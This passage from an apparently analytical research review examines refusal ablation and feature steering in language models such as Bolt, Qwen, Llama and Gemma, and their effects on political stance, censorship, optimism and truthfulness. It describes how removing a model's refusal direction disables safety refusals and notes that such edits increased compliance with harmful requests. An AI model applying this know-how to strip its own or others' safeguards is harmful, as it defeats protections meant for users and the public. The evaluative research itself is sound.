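The edited Bolt answered yes more often to statements from both sides, a pattern called acquiescence. The effect was larger on some direct questions. In Traditional Chinese, its probability of calling Taiwan a country rose from 0.22 to 0.51, and its probability of calling Taiwan part of the PRC rose from 0.42 to 0.60.

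The second of those changes misled Ko at first. In a pilot with 15 questions, each asked once, the edited Bolt switched from no to yes on whether Taiwan is part of the PRC. Ko took this as a sign that training had hidden a pro-Beijing leaning and that the edit had exposed it. The switch happened again in the full experiment, but the probabilities showed that the original model had been close to undecided on that wording, so a general increase in agreement was enough to change its answer. On two similar questions, the probability of a yes stayed below 0.10 before and after the edit.

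Bolt's index rose slightly, by 0.05 or 0.06 in each script, but even that may be mostly acquiescence. Subtracting one probability from the other cancels acquiescence completely only when it adds the same amount to both. In English, the odds of a yes increased by a factor of about 1.6 for Taiwanese statements and almost the same for Beijing ones. That factor raises a probability of 0.63 more than a probability of 0.08, so the gap widens even if the model's preference between the two sides hasn't changed. In Simplified Chinese, the factors were about 1.5 and 1.2, so a small change of stance is more plausible there. These factors are only a rough guide because they come from averages over many statements.

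Bolt is also a weak test of what removing refusal does, because only one of the original model's 243 open-ended answers was a refusal. Rounding erased about half of the edit in 28 of the matrices, and a complete edit might have shifted the model's stance further.

One kind of evasion remained after the edit. When Ko asked in Chinese whether the model supported Taiwan independence, both versions of Bolt usually replied only that they were language models trained by NVIDIA researchers. They never gave this reply in English. The reply has the effect of a refusal, but it seems to be a memorised response that doesn't depend on the refusal direction, or at least not on the part the edit removed.

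### Qwen moved further, but not all the way

A greater tendency to agree with any statement can't explain the change in Qwen, because the model agreed less with Beijing's statements in all three scripts. Qwen's index rose by 0.25 to 0.38.

The change was greatest on the 1989 crackdown. Ko collected 27 open-ended answers about it from each version. The original version refused 23 times, gave the official account the other four times, and never mentioned soldiers firing on civilians. The edited version never refused. The index on the three 1989 pairs rose from about zero to 0.52 in Traditional Chinese, 0.42 in Simplified Chinese and 0.67 in English.

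This fits the prediction that an edit aimed at harmful requests should also remove political refusals. It is only a partial test, because Ko didn't give the models any harmful requests and so couldn't compare the two kinds of refusal. Ko also couldn't confirm how the edit's makers calculated the new weights. If they used political prompts as well as harmful ones, the drop in political refusals would be weaker evidence for the prediction.

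Newly answered questions account for only part of the shift. On subjects other than 1989, the original Qwen refused 3 of 216 open-ended answers, yet the edit still raised its index on the sovereignty pairs by 0.21 to 0.34. The yes-or-no format also left little room for refusal, since "yes" and "no" together received at least 98% of the probability on average. So on Taiwan, the edited version gave different answers to questions that the original already answered.

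The results on 1989 are harder to interpret. The original model gave nearly equal probabilities to the army having fired on civilians and not having fired, which looks more like an evasion than an opinion. The edit may have let through an answer that the model already favoured, much as setting r, the refusal reading, to zero lets through s, the stance reading, in the example of a neuron that computes max(0, s − r). Ko measured only the models' outputs, so the experiment can't show whether the edit revealed an existing stance or created a new one.

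The edited Qwen's answers still reflected much of Beijing's position. It affirmed that Taiwan is part of the PRC with a probability of 0.77 in Traditional Chinese (down from 0.92 in the original model), 0.98 in Simplified Chinese (from 1.00) and 0.80 in English (from 0.90).

In Traditional Chinese, the score for that pair of statements moved towards Beijing, from −0.23 to −0.48, even though the average rose. The original model had tended to affirm both that Taiwan is part of the PRC and that it isn't. After the edit, its probability of affirming that Taiwan isn't part of the PRC fell from 0.68 to 0.28.

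The edited version also kept some of the official vocabulary. The phrase "an inalienable part of China", or a close variant, appeared in 166 of the original's 243 open-ended answers and in 115 of the edited version's. The edited version still used official names for the 1989 protests, such as "political turmoil", without attributing these terms to the Chinese government. In Simplified Chinese, it leaned towards calling the events a counter-revolutionary riot (probability 0.60) but also towards calling them a peaceful pro-democracy movement (0.67).

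Frank's experiment on the smaller Qwen3-8B also left part of the censorship in place. After the safety edit, 35% of the model's answers were still refusals, and others were evasive and followed the Party line. Both results suggest that the refusal direction controls part of these models' political censorship and that the rest is stored elsewhere.

### The effect of the script

Changing the characters in which a question was written could shift the answer more than removing refusal did. This table gives Index S for the 16 sovereignty pairs alone:

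| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, refusal-ablated | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, refusal-ablated | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |

The original Bolt affirmed that Taiwan is part of the PRC with a probability of 0.91 in Simplified characters and 0.06 in Traditional ones. All four versions scored at least 0.92 on the control countries in every script, and their scores differed by at most 0.02 between scripts, so neither model is simply worse at reading Simplified Chinese.

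In Bolt, the gap between the two Chinese scripts is about ten times the effect of removing refusal, which supports Ko's conclusion that script matters far more. In Qwen, the two effects are about the same size. The gap is 0.29 in the original model, and the edit raised the index by between 0.21 and 0.34.

After the edit, the gap narrowed slightly in Bolt, from 0.53 to 0.51, and widened in Qwen, from 0.29 to 0.35. The link between Simplified characters and Beijing's position therefore seems to lie mostly outside the refusal direction.

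Training text is a likely source of the gap between Simplified and Traditional Chinese. Ko sampled 740,000 documents from FineWeb-2, a public collection of web pages for training models, and searched those that mention Taiwan for political terms. Terms typical of Beijing's framing appeared in 14.5% of the Simplified documents and 3.9% of the Traditional ones. Terms that treat Taiwan as having its own state institutions appeared in 4.5% of the Simplified documents and 11.4% of the Traditional ones. A model trained on such text could learn to continue a Simplified sentence about Taiwan as mainland writers usually do. Neither company is known to have trained on this collection, so the counts make the explanation plausible but don't confirm it. Ko could not remove the gap by steering along a script direction, but a four-sentence system prompt almost closed it in the edited Qwen.

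### Wording, compression and the author's position

The name of the state also affects the answers. Ko rewrote the sovereignty statements to use "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the form Taiwan's government uses, and the PRC's full name. Every model's index rose in every script, by 0.10 to 0.33.

Removing refusal had a similar effect with this wording, raising Qwen's index by about 0.36 in each script and Bolt's by 0.03 to 0.07. But with this wording, the edited Qwen did not consistently take Beijing's side on the central question. It affirmed that the Republic of China (Taiwan) is part of the PRC with a probability of 0.80 in Simplified Chinese, but only 0.33 in Traditional Chinese and 0.09 in English. Ko suggests that the formal name may not match the phrase the model learned, because Beijing's usual formula mentions "Taiwan" and rarely the Republic of China.

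Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, argues that such tests should use the constitution of the Republic of China as their reference for factual questions. This choice determines which end of Index S is positive. Someone who preferred Beijing's position and reversed every sign would still find a large shift in Qwen and a small one in Bolt. The choice matters more for which answers count as biased. Four of the 16 sovereignty pairs also involve values or predictions, such as who should decide Taiwan's future, so a higher index doesn't always mean a more accurate model.

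Compression is a greater concern for the comparison, because the two versions differ in precision as well as in refusal. In the edited Qwen, 89 of the 144 changed tensors are stored in 8 bits instead of the original's 2 to 6, and Ko had no version of the original with only the precision raised. The control countries can't rule out an effect of precision, because their scores of 0.92 or more leave little room for improvement. Storing the same 89 tensors of the original in 8 bits and repeating the questions would show how much of the change comes from precision.

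In a pilot study of stock predictions, Fafuła compared an original model with a refusal-ablated one that someone had compressed with a different tool. The results suggested that removing refusal also raised the model's confidence. When Fafuła repeated the comparison without compression, the edited version of one model reported slightly less confidence than the original. A mismatch in compression can therefore reverse the apparent effect of removing refusal on confidence.

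Even without that problem, two models with one edit each are a small sample. Bolt and Qwen differ in developer, design and editing method, so we can't tell from the study why one shifted more than the other. The study also has no control edit along a random direction.

### Side effects on a task that models never refuse

For the full stock study, Fafuła used Google's Gemma-4-26B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, along with a refusal-ablated version of each, both from the same maker. Each model read analysts' reports and the transcript of a debate about a company listed in Warsaw, then predicted whether the company's share price would rise or fall. Each version made every prediction five times, covering 60 companies over 18 weeks, for a total of 5,400 decisions per version and 21,600 in all.

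A small check confirmed that the edits worked. The original models refused all or nearly all of six sensitive prompts, while the edited models refused at most 17%. No version ever refused the stock task.

After the edit, Gemma predicted a market rise 12.2 percentage points more often (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0), and Qwen 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). Before collecting the data, Fafuła had registered the hypothesis that the edit would make the models more optimistic. The market mostly rose over the period, but the original and edited versions received the same evidence, and the difference also appeared in weeks when the market fell.

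After refusal was removed, average reported confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. The fall in Gemma is tiny, though larger than chance would explain. If removing refusal simply made models less inhibited, both would probably have become more confident.

Fafuła also asked each model to write one sentence against its own decision. The edited versions used fewer words expressing uncertainty and more concessions, such as "although". This result is more tentative because Fafuła finalised the list of words after the experiment began.

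General damage to the models probably didn't cause these changes. Every answer followed the required format, and the edited Qwen followed instructions as well as the original did on the study's checks. The edited Gemma's answers were a little less specific about what would change its position.

The stock predictions didn't involve politics, but a more optimistic model might predict better results from any policy it is asked about. Fafuła acknowledges that the shift may reflect a general positivity unrelated to finance. Bolt's greater tendency to answer yes could be another form of this positivity, and Ko suggests that a tendency to answer no is plausibly part of refusing. But in both Chinese scripts, the edited version of Ko's Qwen model answered yes less often overall than the original.

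### The cost on TruthfulQA

Removing refusal also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, but only by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues edited.

A lower score could mean that the edit destroyed knowledge, or that the model still encodes the correct answer but has become more willing to give the popular one. A linear probe for truth can help distinguish them, because its accuracy should fall if the knowledge is gone.

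In a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, the probe distinguished true statements from false ones with 87.3% accuracy before the edit and 86.7% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. But the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model gave the best true answer a higher probability than the best false one fell from 49.9% to 46.3%. Differences in the length and fluency of the answers didn't account for the fall. The edit seems to have changed what the model tends to say while leaving its knowledge largely intact.

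The effect was larger when the model wrote its own answers. The share of answers containing at least one false claim rose from 18.6% to 30.6%, often because the edited model added an invented detail to an otherwise correct answer. In Llama-3.1-8B the share rose from 42.2% to 47.7%, but in Gemma-2-9B it stayed at about 31%. Automated judges graded these answers and agreed only moderately with human graders. Each model also had only one edit, so it is too early to say which models make more false claims after editing, or why.

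People who make refusal-ablated models often check that next-token probabilities hardly change on ordinary prompts. The Qwen edit passed such a check, even though the model's answers to TruthfulQA had become less accurate. The check could also miss a political shift if none of its prompts were political.

Ko's Qwen model repeated Beijing's formula about Taiwan less often after refusal was ablated, so we can't assume that the same tendency makes refusal-ablated models repeat political slogans.

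### No left–right comparison yet

No published study appears to have given an original model and its refusal-ablated version the same left–right test. The closest thing is a proposal in *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The maintainer of a leaderboard for uncensored models planned to give them the Political Compass Test, then considered a 12-axis questionnaire, and also proposed removing the "neutral" option because models could use it to avoid answering. Measuring the effect of removing refusal would require scores for the same model before and after the edit.

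Acquiescence could distort such a comparison. Suppose a questionnaire has 40 right-wing statements and 22 left-wing ones, and an edit raises the model's probability of agreeing with each statement by 0.10. On average, the model will agree with 4 more right-wing statements and 2.2 more left-wing ones. It will appear to have moved to the right even though its preference between the two sides hasn't changed.

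If removing refusal weakens a model's habit of saying no, its votes could change without any move to the left or right. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked language models how they would vote in Swiss referendums. Two of them voted no on 83 to 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones, so weakening that habit could change either model's voting record a great deal.

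A model's measured stance also depends on the type of test. In Barmettler's study, the models leaned left of centre on a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions, but their referendum votes were closest to those of centrist parties. A comparison of original and refusal-ablated models would therefore need both abstract questions and concrete proposals, with a left-wing and a right-wing version of each. The original and ablated models should be stored at the same precision. A third model, edited along a random direction, would show how much of any shift comes from removing refusal rather than from editing the model at all.

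## Does changing political features change what a model refuses?

Ko's comparison tested whether removing refusal changes a model's stance. Researchers have run the reverse experiment in three ways, changing how a model represents politics and then checking what it refuses. Refusals changed each time, though not always in the same direction. Removing political features made Gemma-2-9B refuse more often. Erasing the difference between political and non-political prompts made Llama-3.1-8B refuse less often. In Qwen3-8B, turning a single feature down made the model discuss Tiananmen, which it normally refuses to do, and turning the same feature up made it defend the government. All three experiments used political prompts, and none reported whether the edited model still refused ordinary harmful requests, so they are weak evidence about safety.

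### When steering right produces a refusal

Kabir (2025, revised June 2026) began *When Models Refuse* with 1,000 two-choice questions designed to identify politically liberal respondents, using 874 to estimate steering directions and keeping 126 for testing. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. Each reply counted as liberal, conservative or, if the model refused or didn't answer, "null".

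Kabir first told the models to answer as a person with strong conservative values. Gemma usually did so, but Llama often gave no answer, especially on socially contentious topics. As Kabir then steered the models more strongly towards conservative answers, Gemma gave steadily more of them and few non-answers, while Llama mostly gave more non-answers. In a search for the best layer, steering could move Gemma's probability of a liberal answer from nearly 100% down to 45%, while Llama's stayed between 80% and 96%.

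To explain the difference, Kabir examined each model with a sparse autoencoder of about 131,000 features. The 126 test statements activated 18,458 different features in Gemma and 4,412 in Llama. The average statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama.

Kabir concludes that Llama's refusals reflect a "capability deficit". On this view, Llama has too few internal representations of politics to reason from a conservative perspective, so it gives the stock refusals it learned in safety training. The usual explanation, by contrast, is that the model could answer but has learned not to.

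### A missing ability or a rule?

The figure of 7.3 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes every feature that a statement activated, whatever the feature represents, even though Kabir describes it as a count of political features. A closer measure of political features is the number that responded more strongly, or more often, to one side of the contrasting training data. Gemma had 334 features that responded more strongly and 368 that responded more often, while Llama had 167 and 157, so Gemma had about twice as many by either measure.

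Even that gap may come from the autoencoders. Both had the same number of features and were trained on similar text, but the number of features active at once also depends on how sparse their developers made them, and Kabir's comparison doesn't adjust for this. Llama's autoencoder was also built for the base model, not the instruct model that Kabir tested. A poor fit would make Llama appear to lack features that the autoencoder had failed to find. Alignment training could also have suppressed features that the base model had.

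Other experiments suggest that Llama does have conservative representations. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, a linear probe on the same model distinguished Republican tweets from Democratic ones, and steering the model to the right made it attack Medicare for All. Gurgurov and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B in a conservative direction on the Political Compass Test, and in English it gave a usable answer every time. Llama can evidently produce conservative positions in some formats, so a general lack of conservative representations can't be the whole explanation.

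Llama's null responses were also most common on socially contentious issues, which fits a rule against disparaging groups of people. Safety training could lead a model to treat the conservative option on abortion or LGBTQ+ rights as disparaging a group, whereas the conservative option on tax policy carries no such risk.

A direct test would be to ablate the refusal direction in Llama and ask the questions again. If a rule was blocking the answers, the edited model should give competent conservative answers. If the representations are missing, its answers should be liberal or muddled. Another test would compare Llama's political refusals with the directions that Joad and colleagues estimated for safety refusals and for requests beyond a model's abilities, to see which they resemble. However, a model can claim an inability it doesn't have.

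### Removing 71 political features

Kabir also tested the explanation by editing Gemma. If a shortage of political features causes refusals, removing such features from Gemma should make it behave like Llama. Kabir set 71 of Gemma's most prominent political features to zero and repeated the questions, with arguments for or against each position in the prompt. Gemma had almost never given a null before the edit, but afterwards its null rate rose sharply on most topics.

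This shows that the edit affected Gemma's answers, but not that the political content of the features mattered. Kabir reports no control that set the same number of equally active non-political features to zero, so any sufficiently large disturbance might have produced the same rise. Joad and colleagues included a control of this kind when they steered with refusal features.

The null label is also a problem because it can cover more than refusals. The persona instructions required an answer of strictly A or B, so a response could be labeled null because the model declined, discussed both sides or didn't follow the format. Kabir writes that the edited Gemma often gave generic safety-style responses and less often failed to follow instructions. Kabir concedes that the failures to follow instructions may come from lost capability, but gives no separate counts for the two kinds of response.

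A few features may also account for most of the effect. Kabir scored how strongly individual features changed the next word after the neutral phrase "In my opinion,". One of Gemma's features scored 0.88, while at least three-quarters of them scored almost zero. Removing the 71 features one at a time would show which ones raise refusals and whether those have much to do with politics.

### How LEACE erases a concept

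Yadav and colleagues removed political information with a different method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). They wanted to find out whether models refuse sensitive prompts because the prompts are harmful or because they are political.

*LEACE* (2023) starts from a theorem about linear classifiers, which include linear probes. If two groups of activations have the same average, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activations and always makes the same prediction. This holds for any convex loss, including those usually used to train classifiers. The converse is also true, so hiding a concept from linear classifiers requires making the group averages equal. Of the many edits that would do this, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance.

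The method edits an activation x in four steps:

1. Subtract the average of all the activations, μ.
2. Multiply by a matrix W that "whitens" the result, which means rescaling the space so that activations vary equally in every direction.
3. Keep only the part that lies along the direction associated with the concept, using a projection P.
4. Reverse the whitening with W⁺, and subtract the result from the original activation.

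In a single formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

With only two groups, such as political and non-political prompts, this simplifies. Let δ be the difference between the group averages and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary. If Σ has an inverse, then:

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

LEACE therefore moves an activation along the difference-in-means direction, as directional ablation does, but it calculates how far using a different vector, Σ⁻¹δ. That vector gives little weight to dimensions that vary mostly for other reasons.

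Suppose that political and non-political prompts differ by 2 units on each of two independent features. Within each group, the first feature has a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a standard deviation of 5 because it mostly tracks something else, say prompt length. One long prompt is average on the first feature and 10 units above average on the second. Projecting out the difference-in-means direction and applying LEACE both make the group averages equal, but LEACE does far less damage to this prompt. The projection lowers both of its values by 5, while LEACE lowers them by about 0.4 because it gives little weight to a feature that varies so much within each group.

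Making two groups' averages equal doesn't remove every trace of a concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for a two-way concept, and that a linear score can still rank the two groups differently after their averages match. Suppose a score is −1 for nine in ten political prompts, 9 for the tenth, and 0 for every non-political prompt. Both groups average zero, yet a cut-off at −0.5 would classify 95% of an evenly mixed set correctly. Later layers of a language model are nonlinear and could use such differences too.

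### Refusals after erasing politics

Yadav and colleagues collected 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from censored tweets. For the other half, a language model took questions that are sensitive in China and adapted them to other countries. One prompt asks for evidence that Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, lied to Western Muslims. Another asks for a plan for US protesters to regroup if the authorities arrest their leaders.

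The researchers fitted LEACE on 150 of these prompts and 150 harmful prompts about non-political taboos. They then erased the difference between the two groups while two chat models responded to the full collection:

| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Failed outputs before | Failed outputs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1% | 14.9% | 0% | Not reported |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 9.4% | 9.0% | Not reported |

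Refusals fell by about three-quarters in Llama and by more than half in OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Yadav and colleagues conclude that Llama is highly sensitive to political context. If so, changing political features can remove most of a model's refusals of political prompts.

The last column of the table is a serious gap, because the refusal rate excludes failures:

refusal rate = complete refusals / (complete refusals + partial refusals + answers)

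A failure is an output that is irrelevant, nonsensical, or just repeats the instructions. Suppose Llama originally refuses 63 of 100 prompts and answers 37, and an edit turns 57 of the refusals into nonsense but leaves the other outputs unchanged. Excluding these failures, 6 refusals and 37 answers remain, so the refusal rate is 6/43, or 14%. That is close to the published result, even though the model answers no additional prompts.

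Failures were as common elsewhere in the study. When the researchers replaced each prompt with "Can you answer questions about" its topics, 87% of the unedited Llama's outputs were failures. The refusal rate for these prompts was 26.7%, but that rate excludes failures, and refusals made up only 3.5% of all outputs. Erasure also caused all outputs from LlamaGuard 3, Meta's model for classifying unsafe content, to fail. The standard version of LlamaGuard 3 is a further-trained Llama 3.1 8B, so the same kind of edit might well have damaged the chat model too.

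PromptGuard, a smaller classifier that detects attempts to manipulate a model, labelled 95.9% of the prompts malicious before the edit and 95.7% after. The researchers take this as a sign that PromptGuard doesn't rely on political context. The result also shows that erasure doesn't damage every model, though PromptGuard only has to classify prompts, not write text.

The eraser may also have removed more than politics. The researchers don't give refusal rates for the 150 taboo prompts. If Llama refused the political prompts more often than the taboo ones, the difference between the averages would include part of whatever makes the model refuse, and erasing that difference would reduce refusals directly. Measuring refusals of the taboo prompts before and after the edit would help settle this, and would also show whether the model still declined harmful requests unrelated to politics.

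After the erasure, a classifier that had separated the 300 fitting prompts perfectly fell to 46% accuracy in OLMo and 35% in Llama. Yadav and colleagues count anything near or below 50% as successful erasure. But if the two groups are equal in size, guessing would give 50%, and reversing the classifier's answers in Llama would give 65%. Some information about politics may therefore have survived in Llama.

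### A feature that nobody labelled

Kabir chose political prompts in advance, as did Yadav's team. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses a crosscoder, which needs no political labels. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models given the same text. It reconstructs both models' activations from one dictionary, in which a feature can have a direction in each model.

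Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn features that the models share. To find differences, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model. Features in Qwen's portion are used to reconstruct only Qwen's activations, so they can capture what is specific to Qwen. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, recorded as the models processed web pages and chat conversations.

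Claude Opus 4.1 then described what activated each feature and flagged 251 of Qwen's as potentially concerning. Most of these involved subjects like violence, hacking and sex, but one responded to text about human rights, dissent and persecution in China. The researchers call it a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The crosscoder learned it without labels, but earlier work had led the researchers to expect such a feature, and Claude's instructions listed censorship among the things to flag.

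The feature appeared in every training run, including runs with smaller reserved portions. A similar one appeared when the researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason. This replication is useful but not independent, because both Chinese models share the same origin.

The researchers then steered Qwen with the feature. A strength of 1 matches the highest value the feature reached in the training data, and a negative strength pushes the other way. These are the published examples for Qwen:

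| Subject | No steering | Feature decreased | Feature increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June 1989 | Refuses | Describes protests, troops and civilian casualties | Defends the government's aims without describing events |
| Democracy in Hong Kong | Gives the official position | Says that electoral changes limited pluralism | Gives the official position and praises the security law |
| Uyghurs in Xinjiang | Gives official policy and outside allegations | Details detention, surveillance and forced labour | Praises official policy and rejects outside criticism |
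| Taiwan's status | Gives both sides | Gives both sides | Says Taiwan is an inalienable part of China |

One feature changed both whether Qwen refused and what stance it took. Decreasing the feature made Qwen give a fairly open account of 1989 instead of refusing. On Hong Kong, where Qwen already answered, the same change replaced the official position with criticism. A developer could not use this feature to end the refusals without also changing the stance.

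In the crosscoder example, the edit lifted Qwen's refusal to answer about 1989 and left at least some facts about the event intact. Frank suggests that the same model stores facts about an event along the same direction as the signal to censor it. Qwen may therefore have described the wrong events after Frank's edit because of the direction chosen or because that edit was much stronger.

### One scale for refusal and stance

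The researchers also tested 30 questions about China at steering strengths from −4 to 4, because individual examples can't show how often steering works. Claude rated each answer's alignment with the Chinese government from 1 to 5. In Qwen, increasing the feature raised the average rating and decreasing it lowered it. Coherence ratings stayed high throughout. Steering Llama with a translated version of the feature had almost no effect.

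The scale scores refusal as a moderate political stance, with 1 for an open discussion, 3 for a smooth refusal and 5 for obvious propaganda. A model that refused all 30 questions would average 3, and so would one that discussed half of them openly and answered the rest with propaganda. The averages therefore show that the feature matters, but not how much of the change comes from fewer refusals and how much from different answers. Separate counts of refusals, official answers and open answers would show whether changing the feature at some strength ends the refusals without yet changing the framing.

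At high strengths, the feature also made Qwen bring up the feature's subject in response to unrelated questions. When the researchers asked about controversies in other countries, Qwen started to discuss the Communist Party. Narrower features had similar effects. After the researchers increased one for Taiwan and asked Qwen what was on its mind, Qwen replied that it was the only legitimate government of China. Decreasing the narrower features had no clear effect, so the model may not need a feature to express a political position, even if increasing that feature can produce the position.

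One result from Llama hints that a model's political stance can change while its evasiveness stays the same. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is unique and superior. When they asked for Llama's opinion of the country, it replied that it had no personal opinions and gave a balanced description. When they increased the feature slightly, it repeated the disclaimer but described the country more favourably. This is only one example, and it involves a disclaimer rather than a refusal.

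The same method found a feature for copyright refusals in GPT-OSS-20B. Decreasing it made the model attempt to reproduce song lyrics and passages from novels, though it mostly invented them and became much less coherent. Increasing it made the model raise copyright concerns about harmless questions, such as how photosynthesis works. So a model can have a feature tied to one reason for refusing. The CCP feature might also be like this. If so, decreasing it in Qwen would not affect the model's refusals of harmful requests. Steering Qwen with the feature while it responds to a standard set of harmful requests could test this.

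### Damage or entanglement?

Kabir's edit raised refusals, whereas the edit by Yadav's team lowered them. These results may be compatible, because a model can use political information both to recognise that a prompt is sensitive and to work out what to say. Removing the information used for recognition should reduce refusals. Removing the information used for answering might increase them, as Kabir argues. The prompts also differed. Kabir asked mild questions of opinion, while many of the prompts used by Yadav's team came from censored posts.

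Damage to the models could also explain why refusal appeared to rise in one study and fall in the other, because the two studies score broken outputs differently. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 prompts and answers 60. An edit then garbles 30 of the refusals and 20 of the answers, leaving 10 refusals and 40 answers. Kabir's null rate counts both refusals and garbled outputs, so it rises from 40% to 60%. The rate that Yadav and colleagues use excludes garbled outputs, so it falls from 40% to 20% (10 of the remaining 50).

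Damage is much less likely to explain the crosscoder results. A damaged model might stop refusing, but it would be unlikely to stay coherent while becoming more critical of the Chinese government when researchers push a feature one way and more supportive when they push it the other way. Those results are the best evidence of the three that a political edit can change what a model refuses. They also suggest that Qwen's refusals and its official answers partly share a cause, as does García-Ferrero and colleagues' finding that steering Qwen models away from refusal reduced a combined measure of refusals and government-aligned answers.

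Only García-Ferrero's team has directly measured whether such edits weaken safety. Their edits targeted political refusals, not partisan opinions, and most of them made the models comply with more harmful requests. For left–right steering, the evidence comes from Kabir's null rates and the unusable questionnaire answers that Gurgurov and colleagues counted. Neither shows how a model steered to the left or right would respond to a request for help with a crime.

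## Does alignment training remove political leanings or change how they are expressed?

Kabir attributed Llama's refusals to a shortage of political features. The model might instead have such features, but alignment training, the stage that turns a base model into an instruct model, keeps them out of its answers. If so, a balanced or evasive answer is weak evidence about what the model has stored, and a later edit could bring the leaning back. Researchers can test this by comparing the same model before and after alignment training.

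### One model before and after training

*The Neutral Mask*, Wendy Tam's follow-up to *The Amplifying Mirror*, compares the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Meta made the instruct version by training the base model over several rounds on example answers and on preferences between answers, without reinforcement learning.

Tam gave both versions 84 prompts, mostly unfinished sentences. They covered disputed issues ("Abortion access in America should be"), history, science and everyday matters such as how to cook a steak. For each prompt, she took the activation h at layer 18 and calculated a partisan score:

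s = h·ŵ

Here ŵ is the partisan direction she had derived from congressional tweets, and positive scores are on the Republican side.

| Partisan score | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The range of scores shrank more than fourfold, from 1.753 in the base model to 0.399 in the instruct model. One prompt about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, produced the base model's highest score and widened its range. Without that prompt, the base model's standard deviation would still be about 0.20, nearly three times the instruct model's.

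The instruct model's text also differed from the base model's. The base model wrote about the Heritage Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union in each organisation's own voice, and called abortion access "a right, not a privilege" and Medicare for All a disaster. The instruct model described the organisations from outside and summarised arguments for and against abortion access. Both models gave similar advice about steak.

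Tam also checked the five partisan features she had found with a sparse autoencoder in the earlier study. They were occasionally active in the base model, but none was active in the instruct model on any of the 84 prompts. She then steered both models on 12 prompts, using two of the partisan features (attacks on the Biden administration and progressive advocacy) and three features for writing style. She reports that the two partisan features changed the base model's text, while the instruct model's text stayed balanced. She concludes that alignment training leaves the partisan representation in place but "severs" its connection to the text.

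### Has training cut the connection?

The experiments support a weaker conclusion. Part of Tam's argument is that steering moved the partisan scores of both versions by exactly the same amount, even though only the base model's text followed. But the scores had to move together. If d is the direction of a feature, then:

(h + αd)·ŵ = h·ŵ + α(d·ŵ)

The shift, α(d·ŵ), doesn't depend on h, so it would be the same for any model, or for a list of random numbers.

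Tam trained both the partisan probe and the autoencoder on the instruct model's activations. She acknowledges that the base model's scores therefore can't be read as partisan without a probe trained on the base model. The five policy features do exist in the instruct model, since she found them in its activations on tweets. They had zero activation only on the 84 prompts. That may be partly an artefact of the autoencoder, which keeps the 64 strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero, so a feature that ranked 65th would look the same as an inactive one.

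The two versions may also have received the prompts in different forms. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the instruct model continued the opening "Medicare for All would" with phrases such as "be a nightmare for taxpayers". In *The Neutral Mask*, it started a new sentence, "Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform", as a chat model does when replying to a message. This suggests that Tam used the usual chat formatting the second time. If she also read the activation at the last token, the instruct model's scores came from a formatting token identical across prompts, while the base model's came from the prompts' own words. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations at that point vary along only a few dimensions, so scores there might bunch together whatever training had done to the model's politics. Giving both versions identical text and reading the same token would remove this doubt.

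The published examples of steering are less clear than the conclusion. These are the three on political topics:

| Opening and feature | Base, no steering | Base, steered | Instruct, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal diversity programmes, anti-Biden feature | A good idea and the law | A joke about race | Describes the programmes' aims |
| Federal diversity programmes, progressive feature | A good idea and the law | A moral imperative and a strategic necessity | Describes the aims and mentions systemic barriers |
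| Abortion access, progressive feature | A right that many women can't exercise | A right that only some can afford | A debated and complex issue |

Only the first of the three cases shows a reversal, because in the other two the base model was progressive before steering and stayed that way. The instruct model's text also changed slightly, from valuing differences between employees under the anti-Biden feature to removing systemic barriers under the progressive one. Tam notes this shift in framing but considers both texts non-partisan.

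The strongest evidence that the connection was not severed is Tam's own earlier result that the full partisan direction steers the instruct model. Steering with a single policy feature is a much weaker test, because at the same strength each feature moved the partisan score only about an eighth as far as the full direction did, which places each feature roughly 80 degrees or more from that direction. In the later study, Tam also steered both versions of the model along the full direction as a control, but her examples of the resulting text include only single features. Text from the instruct model steered along the full direction would be the most direct evidence on whether the connection survived.

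Tam describes the model's neutrality as real but fragile, and accepts that amplifying the partisan direction can overcome it. This suggests that the link between the partisan direction and the model's text has weakened rather than disappeared.

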